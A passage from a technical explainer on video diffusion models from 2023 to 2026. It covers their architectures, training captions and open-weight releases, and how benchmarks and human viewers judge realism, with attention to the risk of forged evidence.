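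The public version of CogVideoX makes 49 frames of 720 by 480 pixels, which contain 50.8 million colour values. The latent has 13 × 60 × 90 positions with 16 numbers at each, or 1.12 million numbers. This is a 45-fold reduction, close to the 48-fold reduction in Stable Video Diffusion. But CogVideoX keeps four times as many numbers at each position as Stable Video Diffusion, which preserves detail. Because it merges frames, it has only about a quarter as many positions as it otherwise would. Fewer positions mean fewer tokens, which made it practical to use a kind of attention that needs more computation.

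### Comparing every patch with every other

An attention layer calculates three lists of numbers for each token, its query, key and value. The program multiplies one token's query by the keys of the others to score how relevant each of them is. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V$$

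Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $d_h$ is the length of each query, and the softmax function turns scores into weights.

Most open models of 2023 handled space and time in separate layers, which made it hard to track a hand or a face as it moved across the picture. Yang and colleagues say this is why objects making large movements became inconsistent.

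Full attention compares every patch in the clip with every other patch. Patches that show the same hand can use information from one another within a single layer, however far the hand has moved. If a man disappears behind a pillar for a second, the patches that show him afterward can use information directly from the patches that showed him before.

The cost depends on the number of tokens. CogVideoX groups its latent positions into squares of two by two, so each token covers an area of 16 by 16 pixels and, after the first frame, a stretch of four frames. The paper gives the compression factors, and the configuration file of the 5-billion-parameter version on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, confirms the number of frames and the size of the patches. A clip therefore contains

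$$\left(1+\frac{49-1}{4}\right)\times\frac{480}{16}\times\frac{720}{16}=13\times30\times45=17{,}550$$

tokens. Up to 226 more represent the prompt. Full attention compares each video token with all of them:

$$17{,}550^2=308{,}002{,}500$$

If space and time were separate, a spatial layer would compare the 1,350 tokens within each of the 13 latent frames, and a temporal layer would compare the 13 tokens at each of the 1,350 positions:

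$$13\times1{,}350^2+1{,}350\times13^2=23{,}920{,}650$$

Full attention thus makes about 13 times as many comparisons, 308 million instead of 24 million, in every layer and at every denoising step.

With full attention, the clip takes less than 13 times as long to generate, because comparing tokens is only part of the computation. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) gives the number of operations in one self-attention layer as $8\ell d^2+4\ell^2d$, where $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the width of the network. Only the second term comes from comparing tokens. In the larger CogVideoX, which has a width of 3,072, that term accounts for about three quarters of the layer's operations. The transformer also has other layers that process each token separately, and these require the same amount of computation with either kind of attention. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one denoising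 step at 720 by 480 pixels took 2.11 seconds with full attention and 1.26 seconds with separate attention. At 1,360 by 768 pixels, it took 9.60 seconds with full attention and 4.17 seconds with separate attention.

There is less evidence on how much full attention improves the video. When Yang's group replaced it with separate attention, the FVD was much higher early in training, and training was unstable and prone to collapse. This was only one comparison, by the developers of one model, but Tencent also chose full attention for its model. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), the paper on that model, cites its performance, its suitability for both pictures and video, and its ability to use software written to speed up language models. The models of 2024 also had better encoders, more parameters and more training video than those of 2023, so full attention probably explains only part of why their clips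 were steadier.

Full attention also helps explain why most clips remained short. One minute of video at CogVideoX's settings would contain 163,350 tokens. It would be ten times as long as a six-second clip but need 87 times as many comparisons between tokens. OpenAI has never explained how Sora generated minute-long videos.

Later researchers looked for ways to make fewer comparisons. *Efficient-vDiT* (2025) left some out of CogVideoX's attention layers, which made the attention calculation 1.72 times faster at similar quality. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) limited CogVideoX's attention to three-second segments and added a different kind of layer to connect them. *DeltaRAE* (2026) describes an encoder and decoder for clips of 1,440 frames, a minute at 24 frames a second. They skip comparisons between some blocks of frames, so going from 720 frames to 1,440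 doubles the time for each step instead of quadrupling it.

### Captions written by software

Developers also changed the captions on their training videos. Stability AI's captioning software had often described only the middle frame of a clip. For Sora, OpenAI trained a separate model to write highly descriptive captions and used it to caption every training video. OpenAI had first used this recaptioning for its image generator, DALL·E 3. It improved the quality of Sora's videos and how well they followed the prompt.

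In the method Yang and colleagues published, one program wrote a short caption for each clip, and another described a frame from every two seconds in detail. OpenAI's GPT-4 then combined the descriptions into one account of events in order. Doing this for millions of clips would have been slow, so the group used 50,000 of GPT-4's summaries to train a smaller model for the job, and later trained a single model that could caption a video directly. For one clip, the older software wrote that a crab was walking on the beach with a light bulb on its back. The new captions also described the colour of the crab's legs, the texture of the sand and the way the light grew brighter.

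*HunyuanVideo* splits each caption into fields, including the background, the lighting and the type of shot. Tencent also trained a program to recognise 14 kinds of camera movement and added its labels to the captions. One of the labels is "handheld shot", so a user can ask for the unsteady look of an amateur recording.

A model trained on long captions works best with long prompts, which few people want to write. OpenAI used a GPT model to expand short prompts before they reached Sora, and CogVideoX's developers recommend the same. A user who types a few words may therefore get a rich scene more easily, but the details added by the language model make it harder to produce a specific one.

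The captioning software can also help to imitate a real recording. Yang's group used it to caption existing videos, gave only the captions to CogVideoX and got new clips that closely resembled the originals.

### The open-weight models

Within ten months of Sora's announcement, five groups had released open-weight video models based on diffusion transformers.

| Model | Developer and release | Parameters | Longest standard clip | Largest picture | Licence | Hardware for one clip |
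|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora 1.2 | HPC-AI Tech, June 2024 | 1.1 billion | About 15 seconds | 1,280 × 720 | Apache 2.0 | One data-centre processor |
| CogVideoX-5B | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua, August 2024 | 5 billion | 6 seconds | 720 × 480 | Its own | 26 GB of graphics memory, or about 5 GB at lower speed |
| Mochi 1 | Genmo, October 2024 | 10 billion | 5.4 seconds | 848 × 480 | Apache 2.0 | About 60 GB |
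| LTX-Video | Lightricks, November 2024 | 2 billion | 5 seconds | 768 × 512 | Its own, with limits on use | A consumer graphics card |
| HunyuanVideo | Tencent, December 2024 | 13 billion | 5 seconds | 1,280 × 720 | Its own, excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea | About 60 GB |

Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use.

Open-Sora was an attempt, unconnected with OpenAI, to reproduce Sora cheaply and in public. Its developers released the training code as well as the weights. The first version, in March 2024, made clips of about two seconds, and version 1.2 made clips of about 15. The model handled space and time in separate attention layers, which reduced the computation needed for long clips. Its video encoder also merged four frames into one but stored only four numbers at each latent position. Two rival groups, Yang's and Tencent's, tested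 this encoder and found that it restored videos less accurately than their own, so Open-Sora's extra length came with a loss of detail.

CogVideoX puts the prompt's tokens and the video's tokens in one sequence, so the same attention layers compare words with patches and patches with each other. Because the two kinds of token have very different numerical ranges, the network rescales them separately. Yang's group trained the model on about 35 million clips, averaging six seconds each, and 2 billion images. The group used software to reject clips that had shaky camerawork, showed people talking continuously with little movement, or were recordings of phone and computer screens. Like Stability AI's filters, these filters removed much of the kind of footage people offer as evidence. The last round of training used only the best 20% of the clips, and the group reports that this stopped the model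 from generating subtitles and watermarks.

The CogVideoX paper describes ten-second clips of 1,360 by 768 pixels, but the versions released in August 2024 made only six-second clips of 720 by 480. According to Hugging Face's page for the smaller, 2-billion-parameter version, *CogVideoX-2B*, that model took about 90 seconds to make a clip on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, and the larger model took about 180. With memory-saving settings, the smaller model needed only about 4 GB of graphics memory, far less than the original CogVideo. Its Apache licence was also freer than the larger model's licence.

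Mochi 1 merges every six frames into one, rather than every four, and uses full attention across all 44,520 tokens in a clip. Genmo, a company in San Francisco, gave the part of the network that processes video nearly four times as many parameters as the part that processes text. At launch Genmo recommended at least four of Nvidia's H100 processors, but users soon ran the model on a single card. The company said it had optimised Mochi 1 for photorealistic video and that the model did badly at animation.

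Lightricks took compression much further with LTX-Video. Its encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 32, merges every eight frames, and stores 128 numbers at each position. A five-second clip becomes only 6,144 tokens, about a third as many as in CogVideoX. Yang's group had struggled with much milder compression, evidently because of their encoder or its training rather than a general limit. To recover fine detail, Lightricks had the decoder do the last step of noise removal while it produced the pixels. On an H100, the model generated five seconds of video in two seconds.

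HunyuanVideo was the largest open-weight video model when Tencent released it. It makes clips of 129 frames at 1,280 by 720 pixels. Its encoder compresses video by the same factors as CogVideoX's, and its patches are two by two, so a clip has 118,800 tokens and each attention layer makes about 14 billion comparisons. HunyuanVideo processes the prompt with a language model that also accepts pictures, whereas earlier models mostly used older networks. The first 20 blocks of the transformer process words and video separately, and the remaining 40 process them together. Tencent trained the model in stages, starting with small, short clips and tightening its filters at each stage. The last stage used about a million clips that people had selected for their appearance and movement. Other filters removed watermarks, borders and logos.

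### Movie Gen

Meta published the year's most detailed research paper on video generation in October 2024. *Movie Gen* (2024) describes a transformer with 30 billion parameters that makes clips of up to 16 seconds at 16 frames a second. Its encoder shrinks the video by eight in height, width and time. A clip of 256 frames at 768 by 768 pixels becomes

$$32\times48\times48=73{,}728$$

tokens, or about 5.4 billion comparisons in each attention layer. Language models can skip about half of their comparisons, because each word depends only on the words before it. In Movie Gen every frame can also draw on later ones, so Meta could not save time in this way. A second model with 7 billion parameters then enlarges the finished clip to 1,080 lines.

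Movie Gen learns by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that HunyuanVideo also uses. The program mixes a real clip's latent, $X_1$, with pure noise, $X_0$:

$$X_t\approx tX_1+(1-t)X_0$$

As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to video. The network receives the mixture and predicts the direction of that line, $X_1-X_0$. To generate a clip, the program starts with noise and takes many small steps in the predicted direction. Older diffusion schedules never quite reached pure noise in training, even though generation started from it. Flow matching includes pure noise in training, and it performed better than ordinary diffusion in Meta's tests.

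Meta trained its model on about 100 million clips and a billion pictures, using as many as 6,144 H100 processors at once. It described the data as a mix of licensed and publicly available datasets. Training began with low-resolution pictures, then added low-resolution clips, and ended with higher-resolution pictures and clips, which took most of the computation. Software wrote the captions, which were about 100 words each. At least 60% of the clips in the final high-resolution set contained people, because Meta had searched for footage that matched a list of 600 human actions and expressions. The models of 2023 had been weak at depicting people.

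Three additions to the basic model matter more for evidence than the length of its clips. One version could use a picture of a person to generate a video of them in any scene the user described. Another could edit an existing video from a written instruction, such as by replacing the background with a park and a lake. A separate 13-billion-parameter model generated sound effects and music to match the video. The edited videos fall between face manipulation and full generation, because the model redraws the whole frame but takes the event from a real recording. A checker might still find that original recording.

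Meta did not release Movie Gen's weights. The Decoder's *Meta unveils Movie Gen AI model for video image and audio generation* reported that the model was for research only and that Meta wanted to work with filmmakers before any release.

### Kling, Dream Machine and Gen-3 Alpha

Three companies made this kind of video widely available before OpenAI did. The Chinese company Kuaishou opened Kling to testers in China on 6 June 2024 and to users elsewhere in July. It advertised clips of up to two minutes, but early users could make only five seconds at a time. Luma AI, an American company, launched Dream Machine on 12 June, which made five-second clips and let users generate some for free. Runway opened Gen-3 Alpha to paying customers on 1 July, with clips of up to ten seconds. All three worked through a website or app, so users needed no special hardware.

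None of these companies published enough to allow a technical comparison. The available tests were run by competitors, and each competitor's own model won. *Movie Gen* ranks Meta's model above Gen-3, Luma's model and Sora in overall video quality. Sora was not on sale at the time, and according to The Decoder, the comparison used examples OpenAI had shown. Tencent had 60 people judge videos from more than 1,500 prompts and reported that HunyuanVideo beat Gen-3, Luma 1.6 and three leading Chinese models, mainly because of its movement.

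Yang's group compared CogVideoX-5B with the July 2024 version of Kling on 100 prompts. CogVideoX scored 2.74 out of 5 and Kling 2.17. The scoring rules capped a clip at 2 if it failed to follow the prompt, which favoured the model that followed prompts more closely. For following prompts, CogVideoX scored 0.495 out of 1 and Kling 0.367, so neither did so reliably. The results are weak evidence for any ranking, but they suggest that by the end of 2024 a free model could produce clips roughly comparable to the commercial ones.

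### What came after

In 2025 Google's Veo 3 generated speech, sound effects and background noise along with the picture, so a forger no longer needed a separate tool to make an invented person speak.

Open-weight models also kept improving. Alibaba released Wan 2.1 in February 2025 under the Apache licence, in a 14-billion-parameter version and a small one that ran on about 8 GB of graphics memory. Its encoder and patches reduce a clip by the same factors as CogVideoX's. Tencent made its next model smaller. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 8.3 billion parameters, down from 13 billion, that uses a faster form of attention and a separate network to enlarge the picture. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models on cause and effect in *YoCausal*. Wan 2.2 came first, but all of the models did worse than people.

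The leading commercial models of 2026 included Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. Seedance 2.5 could produce 30 seconds of video in a single generation, still half the minute that OpenAI had announced for Sora more than two years earlier.

OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025 with an app that let people put themselves into short videos, and fakes made with it soon spread on other platforms. On 24 March 2026 the company announced that it would close the service. Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that Sora was using a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. Sora's researchers would continue to work on simulating the world, now to help train robots. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*, OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding tools and business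 customers.

OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and the API, which let other companies' software use Sora, on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A company can withdraw a hosted service, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded, so CogVideoX and the other open models of 2024 remain usable. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also planned to delete users' data permanently after the final deadlines. An investigator who later wants to trace a Sora clip to an account may find that the records no longer exist.

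## What benchmarks show about realism and diversity

Video model developers ran most of the 2024 comparisons between models, and their own models won. Benchmarks are meant to make comparisons fairer by giving every model the same prompts and scoring the clips by fixed rules. The results still depend on which qualities the rules score highly, and "realistic" can mean at least four things.

A clip can have sharp frames without smears or noise, consistent motion (a dog keeps the same markings as it runs), physically plausible events, and a close match to the prompt. A model may achieve some of these and not others. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, had Runway's Gen-3 Alpha continue a scene in which a burning match goes into a glass of water. Every frame looked real, but as the flame touched the water, a candle appeared from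 nowhere and the match lit it.

A mismatch between a video and its prompt limits what a forger can make. Someone who wants a clip of a blue van hitting a cyclist can't use a clip of a red van driving past, however good it looks. The mismatch rarely helps viewers recognize a fake, because they don't normally see the prompt.

### Fréchet Video Distance

For years the usual score was the FVD, which Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*. They wanted one measure that took account of visual quality, coherence over time and variety. To calculate it, a program runs a set of real clips and a set of generated clips through I3D, a network that learned to recognise human actions. I3D turns each clip into a list of numbers, called features. The program then compares the two sets of features:

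$$\text{FVD}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated clips. The covariances $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how widely the features vary and which of them vary together, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first part of the formula measures how far the average generated clip is from the average real one. The second part compares the spread. If there were only one feature, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, the formula would shrink to

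$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

A model that made the same excellent clip every time would have a $\sigma_g$ of zero, so it would do badly on the second part. But the final number doesn't show whether a model lost points for poor clips or for repetitive ones, and no part of the formula measures whether the clips match the prompt.

In the Stable Video Diffusion paper, Blattmann and colleagues list FVD scores on UCF-101, a set of clips showing 101 kinds of human action. None of the models had trained on it for this test, and lower scores are better. CogVideo scored 701.59 with English prompts, Video LDM 550.61, Make-A-Video 367.23 and Stable Video Diffusion 242.02. The score fell by about two thirds between CogVideo in 2022 and Stable Video Diffusion in late 2023, but not steadily, since the older Make-A-Video did better than Video LDM.

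The rivals' scores came from their own papers. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) warns that details as small as image compression settings can change an FVD, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. The paper reports that FVD was most useful for comparing slightly different versions of one model. The experiments on Video LDM's temporal layers and decoder compared such versions, so they are safer evidence than the UCF-101 list.

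A more serious problem is that FVD is barely sensitive to bad motion. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, distorted real videos in two ways. In one set they warped or blurred every frame of a clip identically, and in the other they varied the distortion from frame to frame, so the picture wobbled or flickered. The individual frames were about equally bad in both sets, according to a related score for still images. The FVD of the wobbling set was only 16.8% higher on UCF-101 and 3.6% higher on a collection of face videos. In one demonstration the group made the wobbling frames very slightly less distorted, and that set got the better (lower) score, 310.52 against 317.10, although most people would judge it much worse.

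The group also tested clips with no motion. They generated 16,384 clips with each of several older models, repeated the first frame of each clip 16 times, and picked 2,048 of these frozen clips to make the FVD as low as possible. This reduced the score by 32% to 55%. For one model of time-lapse skies, the chosen frozen clips scored 115.55, while its ordinary moving clips scored 157.13.

Ge's group traced the bias to I3D. A network can recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone, so its training does little to teach it how the player moves. The group then replaced I3D with VideoMAE-v2, which had learned from unlabelled video and been trained further on clips in which the movement matters. With this network, choosing among frozen clips lowered the score by at most 13%. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes how to calculate how much of a distance lies in directions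 linked to appearance and how much in those linked to flicker.

Most of the models in these experiments were narrower than Stable Video Diffusion, but *FETV* found that FVD also agreed poorly with human ratings of the text-to-video models of 2023. The UCF-101 scores are therefore reasonable evidence that models got better at generating frames with the right content, but weak evidence that the motion became realistic. The scores also don't measure how sharp a clip is at full size, because the program first shrinks every clip to a small square.

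### Scoring one quality at a time

*VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single score with separate scores for 16 dimensions, each with its own set of about 100 prompts. Seven dimensions cover how the video looks, whatever the prompt. For subject consistency, a network extracts features from each frame, and the score is high if they stay similar throughout the clip. Flicker is the average difference between neighbouring frames in static scenes. Other programs rate smoothness, beauty and faults such as blur and noise. The remaining nine dimensions cover how well the video matches the prompt. For example, if the prompt mentions a dog and a bench, object-recognition software checks whether both are there.

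A frozen clip would score well on consistency, flicker and smoothness, so VBench also scores the amount of movement. In the early results, the first version of VideoCrafter scored highest of four models for movement, with 89.72%, but lowest for subject consistency, with 86.24%. CogVideo scored highest for consistency, and its clips moved least.

Huang's group compared the automatic scores for each dimension with human judgments. Annotators saw pairs of clips made from the same prompt and chose the better one, judging only one dimension. The automatic scores agreed closely with their choices, but the comparison covered only four models.

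Most people quote VBench's overall score, which hides much of this detail. *T2V-Turbo-v2* (2024) gives the formula:

$$\text{Total}=\frac{4\times\text{Quality}+\text{Semantic}}{5}$$

The semantic score, which measures how well a clip matches its prompt, makes up only a fifth of the total. Movement has half the weight of each other dimension in the quality score, or about 6% of the total. The four dimensions on which a frozen clip does well make up about half of the total, so developers who want a high score have a reason to produce clips with little movement.

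The scores on separate dimensions are more informative. Those below for the two older models come from Huang's group. The rest come from *Motif-Video 2B* (2026), which reprints VBench's public leaderboard.

| Dimension (%) | CogVideo, 2022 | ModelScopeT2V, 2023 | CogVideoX-5B, 2024 | HunyuanVideo, 2024 | Sora, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 92.2 | 89.9 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
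| Amount of movement | 42.2 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 70.8 | 79.9 |
| Visual appeal | 38.2 | 52.1 | 61.9 | 60.4 | 63.5 |
| Freedom from blur and noise | 41.0 | 58.6 | 63.3 | 67.6 | 68.3 |
| Requested human action | 78.2 | 92.4 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 98.2 |
| Several requested objects together | 18.1 | 39.0 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Objects in the right positions | 18.2 | 33.7 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 74.3 |
| Requested setting | 28.2 | 39.3 | 52.0 | 53.9 | 57.0 |

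The open models of 2024 produced more consistent video than ModelScopeT2V, with no less movement and in clips more than twice as long. Composition improved most. ModelScopeT2V put objects in the right positions about a third of the time, and CogVideoX-5B more than two thirds. The detailed captions of 2024 probably helped. Correct placement matters more than slightly sharper images to a forger who needs, for example, a policeman to the left of a burning car.

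The totals are much closer together, at 81.91 for CogVideoX-5B, 83.24 for HunyuanVideo and 84.28 for Sora. Changing the prompts can affect the total as much as changing the model. CogVideoX1.5-5B, a later version, scores 82.17 on the leaderboard but 80.3 in *SkyReels-V2* (2025), which used VBench's longer prompts.

Liu, Cun and colleagues (2023) fitted the scores in *EvalCrafter* to people's opinions. They ran five models on about 700 prompts and had seven people rate the clips from 1 to 5. They calculated 17 automatic measures and used linear regression to find the weights that best predicted the ratings. The weighted measures form four scores, for visual quality, agreement with the prompt, motion, and consistency over time.

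On clips the group had kept out of the fitting, the weighted mixture correlated only loosely with people's ratings (0.55 for visual quality and 0.32 for agreement with the prompt). For consistency, one of the automatic measures did better alone (0.69) than the mixture (0.57). The rankings also differed between papers. In the VideoCrafter1 paper, Pika had a higher EvalCrafter score for visual quality than VideoCrafter1, but in Liu's own table VideoCrafter1 is ahead by 0.08 points.

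Raters liked Gen-2 best overall even though it followed prompts relatively badly, and they tended to give lower motion ratings to clips with more movement. Benchmark raters see the prompt and still forgive a mismatch if the video is attractive.

### Turning votes into ratings

Many comparisons skip automatic measures and simply ask people which of two clips they prefer. The Elo system turns such votes into a ranking. Every model has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model should win:

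$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

With equal ratings, each model should win half the votes. A lead of 100 points predicts 64%. After each vote the program moves the winner up and the loser down by the same amount, in proportion to how surprising the result was:

$$R_A\leftarrow R_A+K(S-P)$$

$S$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, $P$ is the prediction, and $K$ sets the size of each rating change. A strong model therefore gains few points for beating a weak one and drops many for losing to it.

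Xie and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method in 2026, when they asked 40 people which of two clips showed more plausible cause and effect. Each person judged 25 pairs on a five-point scale, with "clearly better" for one clip or the other at each end. The calculation corrected for people who favoured extreme answers, prompts that made differences easy to see, and any habit of choosing the clip on one side. Zero was the average score of the 13 open models tested. Wan 2.2 came first with 1.43, followed by Wan 2.1 with 1.26 and HunyuanVideo with 0.58. CogVideoX-5B scored −0.06, and the original AnimateDiff from 2023 scored −0.83. These human ratings support the trend in the VBench scores.

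These ratings compare models only with one another. A model could win every vote without making a clip that anyone mistook for a real recording, so a high rating is weak evidence that its videos can deceive people. The votes also don't show which model leads today, because Xie's group tested only open models and did not test Kling 4.0 or Seedance 2.5.

### The range of scenes

A method's diversity is the range of subjects, places, events and camera styles it can produce. The prompts in text-to-video benchmarks suggest what developers expect. Huang and colleagues collected prompts from the internet and selected 100 for each of eight categories: animals, architecture, food, humans, lifestyle, plants, scenery and vehicles. Liu's group started with more than 600,000 prompts from real users and ended up with four main subjects, 50 visual styles and 20 camera movements. *FETV* has 619 prompts,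 including 78 about things that don't happen, such as a cat driving a car.

The face datasets are much larger than VBench but cover a much narrower range of content. Facebook's DFDC has 104,500 fake clips, more than a hundred times the number of VBench's category prompts, yet almost all of them would fit into a single one of VBench's eight categories. Celeb-DF draws on celebrity interviews. These datasets vary in ways that matter for faces, such as the person, the lighting and the room, but the event in each fake comes from the real footage.

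The models of 2023 followed prompts unevenly. In the *FETV* ratings, they could usually control colours and the camera's viewpoint but struggled with the number of objects, the direction of movement and the order of events. Many disputes are about the order of events, such as who pushed first. Liu and colleagues found that no model could follow an instruction about camera movement from the prompt alone, and that most failed to produce legible writing when asked for it, which would have made a street sign or number plate unreadable.

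More training video of a subject did not guarantee better results. People make up 26% of the WebVid training set, more than any other category, but the generated clips of people in the VBench tests were among the worst. Food makes up only 11%, yet the food clips almost always looked the most attractive. Huang's group suggested that the quality of the footage mattered more than the amount.

The benchmarks provide little information about the camera styles that matter to a court or newsroom. None of VBench's eight categories covers how footage was recorded, such as on a phone or security camera. Its quality scores also count noise, blur and overexposure as faults, so a model would lose points for perfectly imitating a cheap doorbell camera. None of its 16 dimensions measures how much clips from the same prompt differ, so a model could generate nearly the same street every time without penalty.

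### Testing physics

By 2025 the leading models scored well enough on appearance that researchers wanted harder tests. In *VBench-2.0*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the old target "superficial faithfulness" and the new one "intrinsic faithfulness". Their benchmark has 18 dimensions in five groups, covering areas including physics, common sense and human motion. VideoPhy, a 2024 benchmark, relies on judgements of whether a clip looks physically plausible, which can miss errors when a clip looks plausible but shows the wrong outcome.

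Physics-IQ compares each generated clip with footage of what really happened. Motamed's team at Google DeepMind filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it with three cameras, which produced 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of that segment, and has to generate the next five seconds. Most models also receive a description of the scene that does not reveal the outcome.

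The scoring software marks every part of the picture in which something moves and compares the generated clip with the real one. The simplest of its four measures is the overlap between the two areas of movement, divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{Spatial IoU}=\frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

If the dominoes beyond the duck fall in the generated clip but not in the real one, the total area grows and the score drops. The other measures cover when and how much things move, and how far the pixels differ. Two real takes of the same experiment don't match exactly, so the team set the similarity between them as a score of 100.

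| Model | Input | Physics-IQ score | How often Gemini picked out the fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere | Several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen-3 | One frame | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | One frame | 14.8 | |
| Pika 1.0 | One frame | 13.0 | |
| Sora | One frame | 10.0 | 55.6% |

For the last column, Motamed and colleagues paired a real clip with a generated clip of the same scene and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that accepts video, which was generated. Guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives exact figures for only some models. Sora had the worst physics score, and Gemini was least accurate at identifying its clips.

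Some of Sora's low score had little to do with physics. Its clips often cut to another shot or moved the camera, despite instructions to keep it still, and the scoring software counts both as errors. Models given several frames also had an advantage, since those frames show how fast things are already moving. Given a single frame, VideoPoet scored only 20.3. But no model came near 100, and the clips showed plain failures such as solid objects passing through each other.

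In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear or wrong descriptions for 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos, and irrelevant movement in 59. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the movement and tested six newer models on both versions. The two rankings agreed only moderately (0.46, where 1 means identical). Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, behind xAI's Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5. Sora 2 rose from sixth to fifth, mainly because better prompts stopped it from moving the camera. The exact order of models in any one physics ranking is therefore not very reliable. The group also found that Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so tests of a hosted service can go out of date within months.

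### Playing videos backwards

Physics-IQ covers only staged experiments. For YoCausal, Xie's group used 1,232 real videos of everyday events, people, animals and physical processes, and played each one forwards and backwards. They added the same noise to both versions and measured how accurately the models estimated it, which is the task they are trained on, without having them generate any video. A diffusion model usually makes smaller errors on videos that resemble what it learned from. If it has learned that cups break and do not reassemble, its error should be larger when a video of a cup breaking is played backwards.

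The Reverse Surprise Index is the percentage of videos for which this is true, so guessing gives 50%. People who tried to spot the reversed version scored 79.1%, counting each "unknown" answer as half right. The best model, a small version of LTX-Video, scored 58.9%. Wan 2.2 scored 54.2%, HunyuanVideo 52.1%, CogVideoX-5B 49.9% and the original AnimateDiff 45.7%.

Some of the results behind these averages are odd. HunyuanVideo scored 86.5% on human actions, better than people did, but 25.8% on the 500 general clips. Random guessing would almost never score that low on 500 clips, so something about the reversed versions made them easier for the model. Xie's group thinks such models have learned how smoothly pictures change without learning which way time runs.

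The group calculated a second score, the Causality Cognition Index, to separate cause and effect from other clues about time. They had another AI model sort the videos into those with a visible cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, and those without, such as a car driving along a road. The index is the difference between the Reverse Surprise scores on the two sets. People scored 8.7 points, Wan 2.1 scored 5.9 and Wan 2.2 scored 5.5. LTX-Video, which had done best on the first test, scored slightly below zero. Larger models generally did better in the combined ranking, as did newer ones, though less consistently.

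### Whether bad physics gives a clip away

Gemini had trouble identifying Sora's clips as generated, which suggests that a clip can break physical laws and still pass as real. Motamed's team found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but eight entries are too few to rule one out. Gemini is also a poor substitute for a human viewer, because even when it picked the right clip, its explanations often had nothing to do with what the video showed.

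In Xie's study, viewers asked to judge cause and effect ranked the 13 models in roughly the same order as YoCausal did (a correlation of 0.67). VBench's score for visual appeal was almost unrelated to the YoCausal ranking (0.10). So people can see errors in cause and effect when asked to look for them, and a video that looks attractive may still contain them. Neither result shows what people would notice while scrolling on a phone.

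A forger also has choices that benchmarks take away. Physics-IQ includes dominoes, poured liquids and magnets because they are hard, whereas a man talking on a doorstep involves little that could go wrong. The forger can also throw away failures. If a model gets a scene right only one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, twenty attempts will produce at least one good clip about 88% of the time:

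$$1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88$$

Average benchmark scores understate what a person could make by generating many clips and keeping the best one. Repeated attempts help less with collisions, fights and breaking glass, because a model may fail at these every time. Recordings of such events often end up as evidence.

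## Can people tell generated video from real video?

Researchers test whether viewers would take a generated clip for a real recording by mixing generated clips with real ones and asking viewers which are which, because benchmark scores don't show this. They had already run many such tests with altered faces, and those results provide a baseline.

### Viewers and altered faces

In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) put clips from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) on a public website and ran two tests with a total of 15,016 people. In one test, visitors saw a fake next to the real video it was made from and had to pick the fake. Of the 882 people who judged at least ten pairs, 82% were more accurate than the program that won the DFDC competition, which scored 65%. This comparison favoured the people,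 because the program had to judge each clip without seeing the original.

In the other test, people watched ten-second clips one at a time and moved a slider to show how sure they were that each was real or fake. The 304 viewers recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, judged 66% of the clips correctly, recognising 75% of the real clips but only 57% of the fakes. The winning program was right about 80% of the same clips. The average of the recruited viewers' answers was right for 76%.

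Viewers told real clips from fake ones partly by using their skill with faces. Their accuracy fell by four to six percentage points when the researchers turned clips upside down, split the faces or covered the eyes. Viewers were 24 percentage points more accurate on fakes with a flickering face. A fully generated clip may contain no face, so this skill does not always help.

Movement also seems to help people spot fakes. The University of Florida (2026) reported that people did no better than chance at identifying still pictures of fake faces, but did better than detection software with videos. *Is this real?*, the paper on that experiment, suggests that viewers use motion and consistency over time in ways the software could not.

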